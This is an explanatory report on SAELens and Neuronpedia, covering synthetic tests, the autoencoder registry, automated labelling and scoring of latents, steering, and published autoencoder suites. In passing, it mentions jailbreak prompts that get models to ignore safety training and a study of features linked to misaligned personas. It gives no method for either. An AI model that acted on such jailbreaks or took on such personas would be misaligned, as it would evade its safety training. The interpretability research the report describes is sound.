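Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a researcher can't check a trained autoencoder against them. SAELens includes tools, still in beta, that create artificial activations from known features. The researcher sets the number of features, their directions and how often each occurs. Training in a small test takes less than a minute on an ordinary CPU.

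The generator can reproduce several difficulties of real models. For example, the user can create superposition by putting 32 features in a 16-dimensional space. The user can also make some features common and most rare, make certain pairs occur together, or arrange features in families where a specific feature appears only when its general parent does. The library then pairs the autoencoder's latents with the true features as well as it can and measures how closely their directions agree, with 1 for a perfect match. It also measures shrinkage as the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original, which would be 1.95 / 2, or 0.975, in the earlier example.

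SAELens includes *SynthSAEBench*, which compares autoencoder designs on a fixed artificial model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. The maintainers recommend testing autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because they expect most real autoencoders to have fewer latents than the language model has features. Such a test is useful mainly for ruling designs out. Matching pursuit, for example, explained the most variance but was the worst of five designs at detecting the true features. A design that does well has only recovered the kind of features its testers put in, and real models may not represent information that way.

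### The registry and its loaders

To load a published autoencoder, the user gives SAELens two names, one for a release and one for an autoencoder within it. For example, the user can load an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with the release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and the id `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. The library looks up these names in its registry, a file called `pretrained_saes.yaml`, which records where each set of weights is stored and can include the matching pages on Neuronpedia. An autoencoder trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face does not need a registry entry, because users can load it with the repository name and the folder.

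A single SAELens entry can cover many autoencoders. The *qwen3.5-27b* page, for example, lists 128 released by Alibaba's Qwen team, two for each of the model's 64 layers. The target is about 50 active latents per token in one set and about 100 in the other. Each autoencoder has 81,920 latents, for a total of more than 10 million. For every layer, the page gives the hook name in both TransformerLens and Hugging Face's Transformers library, so users of either can find the right location.

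SAELens keeps an autoencoder's settings in `cfg.json` and its weights in `sae_weights.safetensors`. An outside researcher used the same layout for *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set on Hugging Face for an open reasoning model. Other groups store their weights differently, and dictionary_learning, another open training library, has its own layout. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, an autoencoder on Hugging Face trained in July 2026, keeps its weights in `ae.pt` and comes with instructions to load them with dictionary_learning's own code. SAELens can load such files through loaders, short pieces of code that translate one group's layout into the SAELens layout.

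A shared format saves typing and helps prevent errors that are hard to notice. Most sparse autoencoder files contain the same few matrices and biases, but groups differ on whether to subtract the decoder's offset before encoding, whether to rescale the activations, and which point in the model a layer number refers to. A mistake about any of these usually produces no error message, only plausible but wrong values for the latents.

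In October 2025, contributors added temporal autoencoders, a newer design from outside the project, to SAELens. According to the library's notes, they corrected a layer number, added a missing scaling factor and tested the results against the original code from start to finish. Because the library handles such details, a researcher can run one experiment on autoencoders from Google, Alibaba and a doctoral student without writing separate code for each.

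Developers also check the open libraries against one another. That same month, SAELens's developers revised their Matryoshka code to match the version in dictionary_learning. A third library, developed at Fudan University and described in OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, trains, analyses and displays autoencoders. It also takes its activations from TransformerLens.

### Version 6

Much of this flexibility came with version 6, which piwheels' *sae-lens* page dates to 14 July 2025. Earlier versions put the options for every design into one long list, including many that no longer did anything useful. Version 6 gives each design its own class and a short list of settings, so the settings for a TopK autoencoder don't include λ. It also separates the code for training an autoencoder from the code for running a language model, so users can train autoencoders on other kinds of model, such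 as those that process images.

SAELens can now train autoencoders on any language model that TransformerLens supports and on any text-generating model in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A finished autoencoder is an ordinary module in PyTorch, the software framework most AI researchers use, and it accepts activations from any source as long as the vectors have the right length. The registry covers fewer models, because somebody must first train and publish autoencoders for them. It includes sets for GPT-2 Small, several generations of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

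Version 6 also simplified loading. The loading command used to return the autoencoder, its settings and a record of how often each latent was active. Now it returns only the autoencoder. Old code still works but triggers a warning. The loading instructions on McDougall and colleagues' Hugging Face page for Gemma 3 4B still use the old form and link to the library's former address in Bloom's account.

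The SAELens developers issued ten releases between 13 and 28 October 2025, adding Matryoshka training, resumable runs and a loader for Llama 3 autoencoders from the interpretability company Goodfire. The following January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia's blog would also cover SAELens updates, since the website depends heavily on the library. By July, Neuronpedia was reporting a surge of contributions from outside developers. The SAELens maintainers warn that their training advice may change often, and they recommend that anyone using the synthetic-data tools stay on one version of the library if changes would disrupt their work.

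## How Neuronpedia builds, labels and uses a feature page

Each feature dashboard on Neuronpedia covers a single latent and has its own web address. One, for example, covers latent 26,131 of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model from EleutherAI. The autoencoder reads the residual stream after the second of the model's six layers. The stream is 512 numbers wide, and the autoencoder has 32,768 latents, 64 times as many. The label on the page is "references to specific companies and products".

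### From weights to a page

The text for this page came from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Neuronpedia ran the model on 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens, and passed the activations for each token through the encoder. The encoder produced one value per token for each of its 32,768 latents, or about 137 billion values in total, most of them zero.

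Nobody could read all of these, so the software saves a summary for each latent. It keeps the passages with the strongest activations, the share of tokens on which the latent was active (its density), and a histogram of activation strengths. The design comes from Anthropic's dashboards for its own autoencoders. According to the launch post, *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Callum McDougall reproduced them in an open tool, SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia adopted.

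The page also lists the words that the latent promotes, and this part needs no text at all. A language model picks its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, called a logit. A latent's decoder column d is a direction in the same space, so the software can multiply it by the same matrix, as EleutherAI describes:

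$$\text{score of token } t = W_U[t] \cdot d$$

If d is (0.6, 0.8), a token whose row is (2, 1) scores 2.0, and one whose row is (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. The page lists the ten tokens with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest.

This calculation treats the direction as if it went straight to the output. Later layers also read it and may use it for something else, so the list is usually more informative for latents near the end of a model. Latent 26,131 has four layers after it. Its top promoted tokens are an equals sign with a closing quotation mark, an opening bracket with an opening quotation mark, and the word fragments "arias", "ensis" and "iev". These have no obvious connection to companies or products.

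The latent's density also seems too high for its label. The latent was active on 5.734% of tokens, about 240,000 tokens, or one in 17. Unless the Pile mentions companies and products very often, the latent must also be active on a lot of other text. The label may describe only the strongest activations, or it may be wrong.

Two small tables compare the latent with the individual numbers in the residual stream, labeled as neurons. The largest entry in the decoder direction makes up 1.1% of the combined size of all 512 entries, and the best-correlated neuron has a correlation of 0.19 with the latent. The latent is therefore spread over many numbers.

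Other pages are much easier to read, such as the one for a latent labelled as the name "Max", which is active on 0.010% of tokens. The latent promotes "imus", "imize" and "Payne", which complete Maximus, maximize and the video game Max Payne. Because the label came from the text and the promoted words from the weights, their agreement is decent evidence that the label is right.

Rare latents have too few examples. Neuronpedia's page for a latent that promotes "Dashboard" and "DASH" gives a density of 0.003%. The page was built from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, so the latent was active on only about 94 tokens. The passages are also much shorter than the 1,024-token training context listed on the page, so the dashboard can't show a latent that responds only to something several hundred tokens earlier.

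### Writing the label

Most labels on the site are automated explanations, which a language model writes from examples of the latent's activity. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the label on the Pythia page using a method that OpenAI published for neurons in 2023. The software splits the passages with the strongest activations into tokens and writes the latent's activation next to each token. The language model, called the explainer, reads this list and describes in a phrase what the active tokens have in common.

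Visitors can still write labels and vote on them, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. They can also request a new automated label from a different model, using their own account with that model's provider.

OpenAI's method shows the explainer which tokens the latent was active on, but not which words it promotes. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives examples of the resulting mistakes from a set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, and its units have pages like those of autoencoder latents. One unit's label mixed locations, political words and code, although the words it promoted most were all names of cities.

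Another unit is active just before the number 8. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, labelled it "citation numbers". The pattern appears only in the tokens that come next. The tokens on which the unit is active have little in common, and the words it promotes have nothing to do with 8.

Lin's new method, `np_max-act-logits`, therefore gives the explainer more information. For each passage, it shows the token where the latent was strongest, the token that followed, and about 24 tokens of surrounding text. It also shows the ten words the latent promotes most. The explainer's instructions are to look for a pattern in the tokens that followed and, if it finds one, to write "say" and the pattern. With this method, the labels for the two units above became "cities" and "say 8".

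The new labels are also much shorter. The old method described one unit in 23 words, some of them inaccurate, while the new method's label was "sounds". Lin ran the new method on the last ten of the model's 26 layers, where promoted words are most likely to be useful. He warned that it might miss subtle patterns that develop over longer texts, because it relies so much on lists of single tokens, though he hadn't yet found an example of this.

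A short label may not make clear what a latent responds to. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, which lists recent results, shows that two explainers produced different labels for the same latent in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, "con" and "science/tech". Both are understandable, because the sample passage contains the phrase "non-consecutively included", about a study population, but a researcher would draw different conclusions from them. Two explainers from different companies agreed on a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, which both labeled "consciousness".

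Explainers have the most trouble when there may be no pattern to find. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a 2025 revision of OpenAI's method, has produced labels such as "unclear" and "seemingly random tokens in running text", so users can at least see that the explainer found no clear pattern. A later Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer fewer instructions and relies more on its judgement. One latent's strongest tokens included "Lookout", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The explainer had to answer in 3 to 20 words, but it repeated itself for hundreds of words, and the site stored its whole deliberation as the label.

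### Scoring the label

An explainer usually produces a plausible label, so a second step tests whether the label predicts when the latent is active. Neuronpedia's game scored players' labels with OpenAI's method. Another language model, the simulator, predicts the activation on each token from the label and the text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4. Guesses of 0, 10, 0 and 5 would score a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. Guesses of 0, 10, 5 and 0 would score about 0.64, because they are right about the strongest token but have the weaker activation on the wrong token. Scores for real neurons were often far lower. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer that OpenAI tested.

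Simulation is expensive because the simulator must guess for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two cheaper tests. In detection, the scorer reads the label and several whole passages, then picks the passages where the latent should be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the right ones. EleutherAI estimated that its approach could label 1.5 million latents for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

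Neuronpedia uses both kinds of scoring. For fuzzing, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* specifies 100 passages where the latent is active, ten from each of ten levels of strength, and 100 where it isn't. The score averages the scorer's success on each group:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

P and N are the numbers of active and inactive passages, and TP and TN are how many of each the scorer gets right. If the scorer recognises 80 of 100 active passages and rejects 70 of 100 inactive ones, the label scores 0.75. A label so vague that the scorer accepts every passage scores 0.5, no better than random guessing.

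The scores for individual latents are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled and scored about 250 latents at a time in two models, changing one part of the procedure each time. They measured how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between latents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

When the researchers changed only the random sample of examples, the stability of simulation scores was about zero in both models, so a latent's high score on one sample did not predict its score on the next. Detection was little better, at 0.18 and 0.07, but it was the most stable test overall and reached 0.75 and 0.85 when a different model wrote the labels. Fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27 when the researchers reworded the labels, and they advise against relying on it alone.

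Averages over many latents varied much less. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A researcher can therefore learn something from the average score of a large set of labels, but should be wary of choosing the ten highest-scoring latents for further study.

### How often the labels are wrong

The worst figures come from *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), in which Meng, Guo and colleagues checked 200 random latents by hand. All were from one Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder, at layer 31 of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For 155 of them, they could see no coherent pattern in the top examples. They judged Neuronpedia's label accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the full sample, and inaccurate for 22.

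These figures probably overstate the problem for the site as a whole. The autoencoder has about 262,000 latents, and the clear ones were concentrated among the early latents, as expected from its Matryoshka training. Layer 31 also seems to have unusually few good labels. The researchers later had a language model filter the labels at four layers of the same model. At least 48,000 passed at layer 16, not counting those reserved for testing, but fewer than 24,000 passed at layer 31, the fewest of the four. Even so, a visitor who opens a random latent at layer 31 will usually find a label that can't be trusted.

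*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by asking a language model to write new texts that fit a label, then checking whether the texts activated the latent. With Neuronpedia's default labels, between 16% and 38% of the texts did, depending on the model and layer. With labels that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written through Neuronpedia, 19% to 56% did. Stronger explainers helped in most cases, but many of their labels still failed.

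A label can do badly on this test just because it is too broad. Neuronpedia labeled one latent in Gemma 2 9B as being about coding syntax and web development. A text about HTML buttons fitted that label but produced an activation of zero. The system built by He and colleagues described the latent as responding to Dart, a programming language, and a sentence full of Dart terms activated it at 135.54. Neuronpedia's label was true of Dart code, but a researcher relying on it would have looked at the wrong examples.

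The strongest activation previously recorded for that latent was 80.589. The sentence about Dart produced a much stronger one, so the top examples from a collection of text don't necessarily show what activates a latent most. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested this on 512 latents by training a model to write texts that activate a given direction. For 31% of the latents, the best of eight generated texts produced a stronger activation than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. The method failed to activate 11% of the latents at all, so it doesn't fully replace ordinary text.

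Top examples can also make a latent look more specific than it is. Suppose latent 26,131 responds most strongly to company names, but these make up only 1% of the 240,000 tokens on which it was active. Those 2,400 tokens are more than enough to fill the page, so the label "company names" would fit every example shown but be wrong for the other 99% of the tokens.

A typical page shows only a tiny fraction of the activations of a latent that fires often. In March 2025, Lin reported more than 3 billion stored activations, or about 50 for each latent or similar object on the site. Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing uses weak activations as well as strong ones, so it can reveal when a label fits only the strong ones. But the explainer is usually given only the strongest activations, and a poor score doesn't show what the weaker ones look like.

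### Testing and searching with new text

Lin and Bloom knew from the start that top examples could mislead, and gave this as their reason for letting visitors test latents on their own text. The visitor types a sentence, Neuronpedia runs the model and the autoencoder on it, and the page shows the activation on each token. In their demonstration, a latent that seemed to concern Star Wars was active on the names Obi-Wan and Palpatine. A visitor could test latent 26,131 on a paragraph that mentions no companies or products to see whether the latent stays inactive.

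Visitors who don't have a particular latent in mind can search more than 50 million of them, according to Neuronpedia's home page. One kind of search compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of each label, so "dog" can find a latent labelled "puppies". It is fast and covers many models, but it depends entirely on the labels. For example, a search for the Dart language would probably not have ranked the latent from Gemma 2 9B above any other latent with a general coding label.

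The other kind of search doesn't use labels. Neuronpedia runs text through the model and ranks the latents by how strongly they respond. The example in Neuronpedia's older documentation is a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user selects only the two words of the title, the top result is a latent that is active on "Great". This kind of search finds latents with bad labels or none, but the user still has to work out why each one was active.

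In April 2025 the site added a version that shows the top latents for each token. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, tried it on a text about Magna Carta and found a latent for historical references active on 14 tokens. The tool can hide latents above a chosen density, so that those active almost everywhere don't crowd out the rest. It can also hide the special token at the beginning of the text, where activations are often enormous. It searches only one autoencoder at a time.

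Lin also used it to look for a latent that responds to words beginning with z. Absorption often makes such latents miss some words, for example when a separate latent responds to "zebra" instead. He typed in some z-words, raised the density limit so that a general latent would appear, and found a candidate in one of Chanin's Matryoshka autoencoders. It was active on all 427 English z-words he then tested.

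Lin cautioned that this didn't solve absorption. It does show that the latent had none of the gaps he was looking for on the list. But a latent active on every English word would also have passed. To show that this one responds to z in particular, he would have needed to test words that begin with other letters.

The site stores the results of searches and steering, which Neuronpedia says makes them load about ten seconds faster the next time. It doesn't store tests of a single latent in the same way.

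### Steering

Activity alone doesn't show that a latent does anything. The model might represent company names at some location and never use them there. Steering tests this by adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here x is the activation vector, d is the latent's decoder direction, and α is a strength the user chooses. Neuronpedia's *Steering* compares the tool to Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. Neuronpedia shows the ordinary and steered models' answers to the same message side by side. Users can fix the random seed so that repeated runs give the same output.

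To see what α does, suppose x is (3, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Some of x already points along d. The rest, at right angles to d, has a length of 1.8 and carries everything else the model has stored there about the text. Steering leaves this part unchanged, but makes the whole vector longer:

| α | x′ | Length of x′ | Part at right angles to d, relative to that length |
|---|---|---|---|
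| 0 | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 57% |
| 5 | (6, 5) | 7.8 | 23% |
| 50 | (33, 41) | 52.6 | 3% |

Language models rescale their activations before each layer, so the size of the added vector relative to the activations matters more than its absolute size. At α = 5, the input to later layers shifts strongly towards d but keeps the other information usable. At α = 50, little except d remains. A moderate strength makes the model work the subject into its answers, and a larger one makes it talk about nothing else. At still higher strengths, it tends to repeat a few words or produce nonsense. If steering a "cat" latent gives only "cat cat cat", the direction clearly affects the output, but this is little evidence of how the model normally uses it.

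The right value of α depends on the model and layer, because activation lengths vary widely between them. Neuronpedia's example for Gemma 2 2B multiplies a strength of 38.5 by 4, for a total of 154, which is far more than the length of the toy vector above. One way to make strengths comparable is to multiply α by the usual length of x at that location. Meng and colleagues do this when they add a latent's direction to a language model and train the model to describe it in words. A system from He and colleagues works similarly. Both systems can label a latent without collecting any example texts for it.

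Labels from He and colleagues' system did better than those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at producing texts that activate the latent, in all six combinations of model and layer. But they had trained their system to do exactly this, which gave it an advantage. The best version of Meng and colleagues' system agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for between 52% and 81% of latents it hadn't been trained on, after they removed poor-quality labels. Agreement is a weaker test because both labels could be wrong.

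Neuronpedia's documentation describes a negative strength as removing the feature, which is only roughly true. In the example, x has a component of 2.6 along d, so α = −2.6 would remove it exactly. A strength of −5 would leave a component of −2.4, pointing the opposite way, and the model may process that as a new signal rather than as the feature's absence.

The site has two other methods that avoid this problem. One multiplies only the part of x along d by the chosen strength, so a strength of zero removes that part completely, whatever its size. The other caps that part, so a limit of 2 would reduce the component of 2.6 to 2 and leave any value below 2 unchanged. Users can also upload their own direction from any source, such as the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts. Such simpler directions may steer at least as well as an autoencoder's latents.

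### The API

The API covers everything a visitor can do on the website. Inserting `/api/feature/` after the site's name in the address of a latent's page returns the same data in a form that code can read. Requests to other addresses run searches, test latents on new text or steer a model. Most of Lin's test of 427 words was a short loop of these requests, which would have been very tedious by hand. There is also a Python library. Some of its functions, such as uploading a direction, need a free key, according to Neuronpedia's package page.

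Neuronpedia helps researchers without a GPU most when they study large models. At two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model's weights alone take up about 54 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Researchers can query Neuronpedia with just a laptop and a few lines of code, but only for the models that the site keeps running.

Neuronpedia limits steering to 240 requests an hour, and each request returns both the ordinary and the steered output. This limit is high enough for exploring an idea, but an experiment with 1,000 prompts at five steering strengths would take almost 21 hours. In June 2025, when the API had just reached a record 100,000 calls in a day, Lin offered free higher limits for a set period to researchers who emailed him.

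Researchers working on labels and stored examples can download the data in bulk and avoid the limits. In *API and Exports*, Neuronpedia offered to prepare missing datasets within about 48 hours of a request, partly to keep people from overloading the server. Meng and colleagues took their labels and example texts from these files, while He and colleagues got theirs through the API, including the ones from GPT-5 and Claude. Both groups used Neuronpedia's labels to train systems that might replace those labels, though Meng and colleagues had to filter out bad labels first.

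## How laboratories and outside researchers publish through Neuronpedia

Most of the latents on Neuronpedia come from autoencoders that people outside Decode trained. Publishing them takes several steps after training, usually carried out by different people, and some releases have waited months between steps.

### From weights on Hugging Face to a public page

Neuronpedia's README, which Ecosyste.ms copied in April 2026, explains the process using one of Chanin's sets of autoencoders as an example. Chanin trained Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. He then added an entry to the SAELens registry, including the address each autoencoder's pages would have on Neuronpedia. His files were already in the SAELens layout, so they didn't need a loader.

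Next, the contributor runs SAEDashboard, an open-source program that loads an autoencoder through its registry entry and collects the data for the autoencoder's Neuronpedia pages. In the README's example, it runs the model on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens and handles 128 latents at a time, so an autoencoder with 32,768 latents takes 256 rounds. Each autoencoder takes from half an hour to a few hours, depending on the hardware and the model. A script then converts the results to Neuronpedia's format. Finally, the contributor has to email Lin, because outsiders can't upload to the site's storage themselves.

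Anyone can publish an autoencoder that SAELens users can load, but only Decode can put it on the main Neuronpedia website. For large releases, Decode also generates the pages and labels itself.

Months can pass between the release of an autoencoder, support for it in SAELens and its pages on Neuronpedia. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released Goodfire's autoencoders in January 2025 with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. SAELens added a loader for them in October, and Neuronpedia added pages for the 70-billion-parameter model in November, "by popular demand". That model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so letting visitors run it costs far more than storing the autoencoder.

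Sometimes the original laboratory does very little. For example, Neuronpedia's Hugging Face account has a series of repositories from summer 2024 that appear to be converted copies of OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small.

### Google DeepMind's two suites

Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, was the first very large suite to go through this process. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many latents are active. It covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind trained and evaluated the autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues thank Bloom, Lin and Tigges for the interactive demonstration, tools such as feature dashboards, and help with teaching materials.

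A newcomer has 2,000 autoencoders to choose from. SAELens narrows the choice with "canonical" names, which identify a single version for each location, usually one with about 100 active latents. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used these names for two Gemma 2 models. The researchers also needed Gemma Scope's transcoders, which the SAELens release they used couldn't load, so they had to pick a file for each layer by hand. In the first eleven layers, the files they picked ranged from 70 to 115 active latents.

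In November 2025, long after the release, Decode replaced many of the labels on the Gemma Scope pages with ones from a newer explainer and added pages for three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

By then Google DeepMind was about to publish the successor. Gemma Scope 2, announced on 19 December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, trained only to continue text, and a version tuned for chat, which makes ten models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has four autoencoders at each of three locations: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The four combine two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, with two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have 188 layers between them, so the basic set contains

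$$188 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 = 4{,}512 \text{ autoencoders}$$

where the final 2 is for the base and chat versions. The release also has transcoders for every layer, autoencoders with up to a million latents at four depths in each model, and crosscoders, which are trained on several layers at once. The 110 petabytes of stored data were about five times the total for the first suite.

The biggest change in the second suite is its coverage of chat models. Lieberum and colleagues had found that autoencoders trained on a base model work almost as well on its chat version. In the 9-billion-parameter chat model, replacing activations with reconstructions from base-model autoencoders raised prediction loss only slightly more than using autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. The first suite therefore included only a few for chat models. For the second, McDougall and colleagues trained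 each base autoencoder further on conversations, using prompts from two public datasets and replies from Gemma. Researchers who study refusals or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) can now use autoencoders adapted to chat models, where these occur.

McDougall and colleagues thank the same three people, this time also for displays that trace circuits through the new transcoders. In their demonstration on Neuronpedia, McDougall and colleagues concentrate on safety-relevant latents in the largest chat model. One latent that Google DeepMind used to illustrate its announcement responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

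The Neuronpedia pages took longer to publish than the weights. In late January 2026, more than a month after the announcement, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading pages and labels for some models and hoped to finish by 14 February. They said visitors could browse more than 64 million latents, including those from transcoders. The 4,512 basic autoencoders alone have about 628 million latents, so the site covered at most about a tenth of the release. Even at half an hour per autoencoder, one machine would need about three months to generate pages for all 4,512. To study the remaining latents, researchers have to load the weights and interpret the latents without Neuronpedia's labels.

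Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it hoped that others would find the suite useful.

### Fudan, Alibaba and individual researchers

Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai, covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. OpenMOSS has its own software for displaying latents, but it also publishes through Neuronpedia. The page for one latent at layer 20 is based on the same amount of text as the README's example, and GPT-4o-mini wrote its label, "references to time and duration in various contexts". A visitor who can read Google's pages can read this one too. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page also lists a separate set of latents from EleutherAI for the same model, so people can compare how the two groups divided up the same activations.

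Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen Scope in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes two sets of autoencoders for each of seven models, with one autoencoder per layer in each set, for a total of 544 autoencoders. All of them read the residual stream, and each keeps either 50 or 100 latents active per token.

The team wanted to use latents to fix models as well as to study them. In one case, a model answering an English prompt began to mix in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on that answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it while the model wrote. The answer then stayed in English. The team also used latents during training to make such switches less common.

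Neuronpedia has pages for very little of Qwen Scope. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for one middle layer from each of three models, which covers 3 of the 544 autoencoders. SAELens can load many more, including all 128 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Adding an entry to SAELens takes a few lines of text, while each set of Neuronpedia pages takes hours of computing, so SAELens is likely to keep supporting far more autoencoders than Neuronpedia.

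*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the four suites while introducing another for Qwen 3 chat models:

| Suite | Models | Locations in each layer | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
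| Qwen Scope | Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 | Residual stream only | Private |

Individuals usually release much less at a time. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed 14 recent additions, each for a single layer near the middle of a model. Adam Karvonen contributed four for Qwen 3, and Bartosz Cywiński contributed one for Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Three came from Qwen Scope and the other six from Chanin. One layer is enough for labelling, searching and steering, but not for following a computation through the model.

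These small releases fill gaps that the laboratories leave. Chanin's autoencoders are the only ones that Neuronpedia's home page lists for Google's newer Gemma 4. Andy Arditi supplied the site's first autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. He and a colleague, Chen, also used a Llama and a Qwen model to reproduce a study of features linked to misaligned personas, and the site has pages for seven layers of each model.

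### The open-source release

In March 2025, Decode published Neuronpedia's code and data. Until then, researchers with unusual projects had needed Decode to build what they required. For AxBench, a steering benchmark from Stanford, Decode added a way to search and explore "concepts", which are directions that don't come from an autoencoder. Everyone could use the addition afterwards, but Decode had too few engineers to do this for every project. Lin wanted researchers to write the technical parts of their own projects and leave the interface and the scaling to Decode. He expected Decode to keep doing most of the work in the near term.

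The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can run a private copy with its own models and autoencoders without sharing them with Decode. It can also use only part of the system, for example by connecting the website to different software for running models. As an experiment, Lin had an AI coding agent build a small steering app from Neuronpedia's components with a single prompt.

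A new copy of Neuronpedia has an empty database, and its owner chooses which public datasets to import. The README recommends at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Steering a model or testing text on it also requires a server running the model, and the local version supports only one such server at a time. A laptop is enough for GPT-2 Small, but someone who wants to steer a 70-billion-parameter model has to supply hardware that can run it.

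Decode's donation page describes both code and data as MIT-licensed, but the autoencoders behind the pages have their own licences. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists a Creative Commons licence for Gemma Scope 2, an Apache licence for Llama Scope and an MIT licence for Hanna's Qwen 3 transcoders. It used a fourth set with the creator's permission. These licences all allow wide reuse, but a company that builds a product on the weights has to check each one and the terms for the language model itself.

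The public data grew from just over 4 terabytes and 11 models at the March 2025 release to more than 5 terabytes and 43 models, according to the home page in late November 2026. Some of the growth comes from other kinds of data, such as pages for the attention heads of 37 models. The home page also lists a search over 50 million latents. That number is probably old, because the March 2025 data already had 60 million and Gemma Scope 2 added 64 million.

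### Who uses the tools

Papers are the clearest evidence of use, because researchers report in them which autoencoders they loaded and often how. The study of key-value memories used Gemma and Llama autoencoders loaded through SAELens. Meng and colleagues and He and colleagues took labels from Neuronpedia. Giuseppe Birardi, whose work Neuronpedia featured in November 2025, used the site to check automatic summaries of attribution graphs. Other papers use the same public weights but may not use either tool. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, evaluates 44 autoencoders from Google, OpenMOSS and OpenAI, and another six from Alibaba.

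The study of key-value memories also reported that its researchers knew of no published transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* later used some, which it credits to Llama Scope's 2024 paper. If the weights were already online, the earlier team missed them, and a complete registry could prevent this kind of problem.

In mid-2024, the package tracker Ecosyste.ms counted 2,577 downloads of SAELens in a month. In 2026 depscope, another tracker, counted 18,241 in a week, about 30 times the earlier rate. The number of people using SAELens has probably grown by much less. Many software projects automatically reinstall all their packages every time a developer changes the code, and download counts often include these reinstalls. According to pepy.tech's page for *torchlens*, a different interpretability package, its figures include them. One busy project could therefore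 add hundreds of downloads, while a researcher who installs SAELens once and uses it for a year adds one.

SAELens had about 1,000 stars on Decode Research's GitHub page in late 2025, and Neuronpedia had 794 the following April. A star is a bookmark, and many people who add one never run the code. Contributing takes more effort, and Decode Research listed 58 contributors to SAELens in December 2025. In July 2026, Neuronpedia thanked four more developers by username, along with Chanin. But GitHub counts someone who corrected a typo the same as someone who wrote a new training method, so the total is a poor measure of how many people could take over if Chanin left.

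Heavy use is also weak evidence that sparse autoencoders work. The study of key-value memories used them to argue that parts of the original model are nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are just neurons. Both papers needed good access to public weights and count as use, but their results give researchers less reason to train more sparse autoencoders or transcoders.

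### A shared host and closed models

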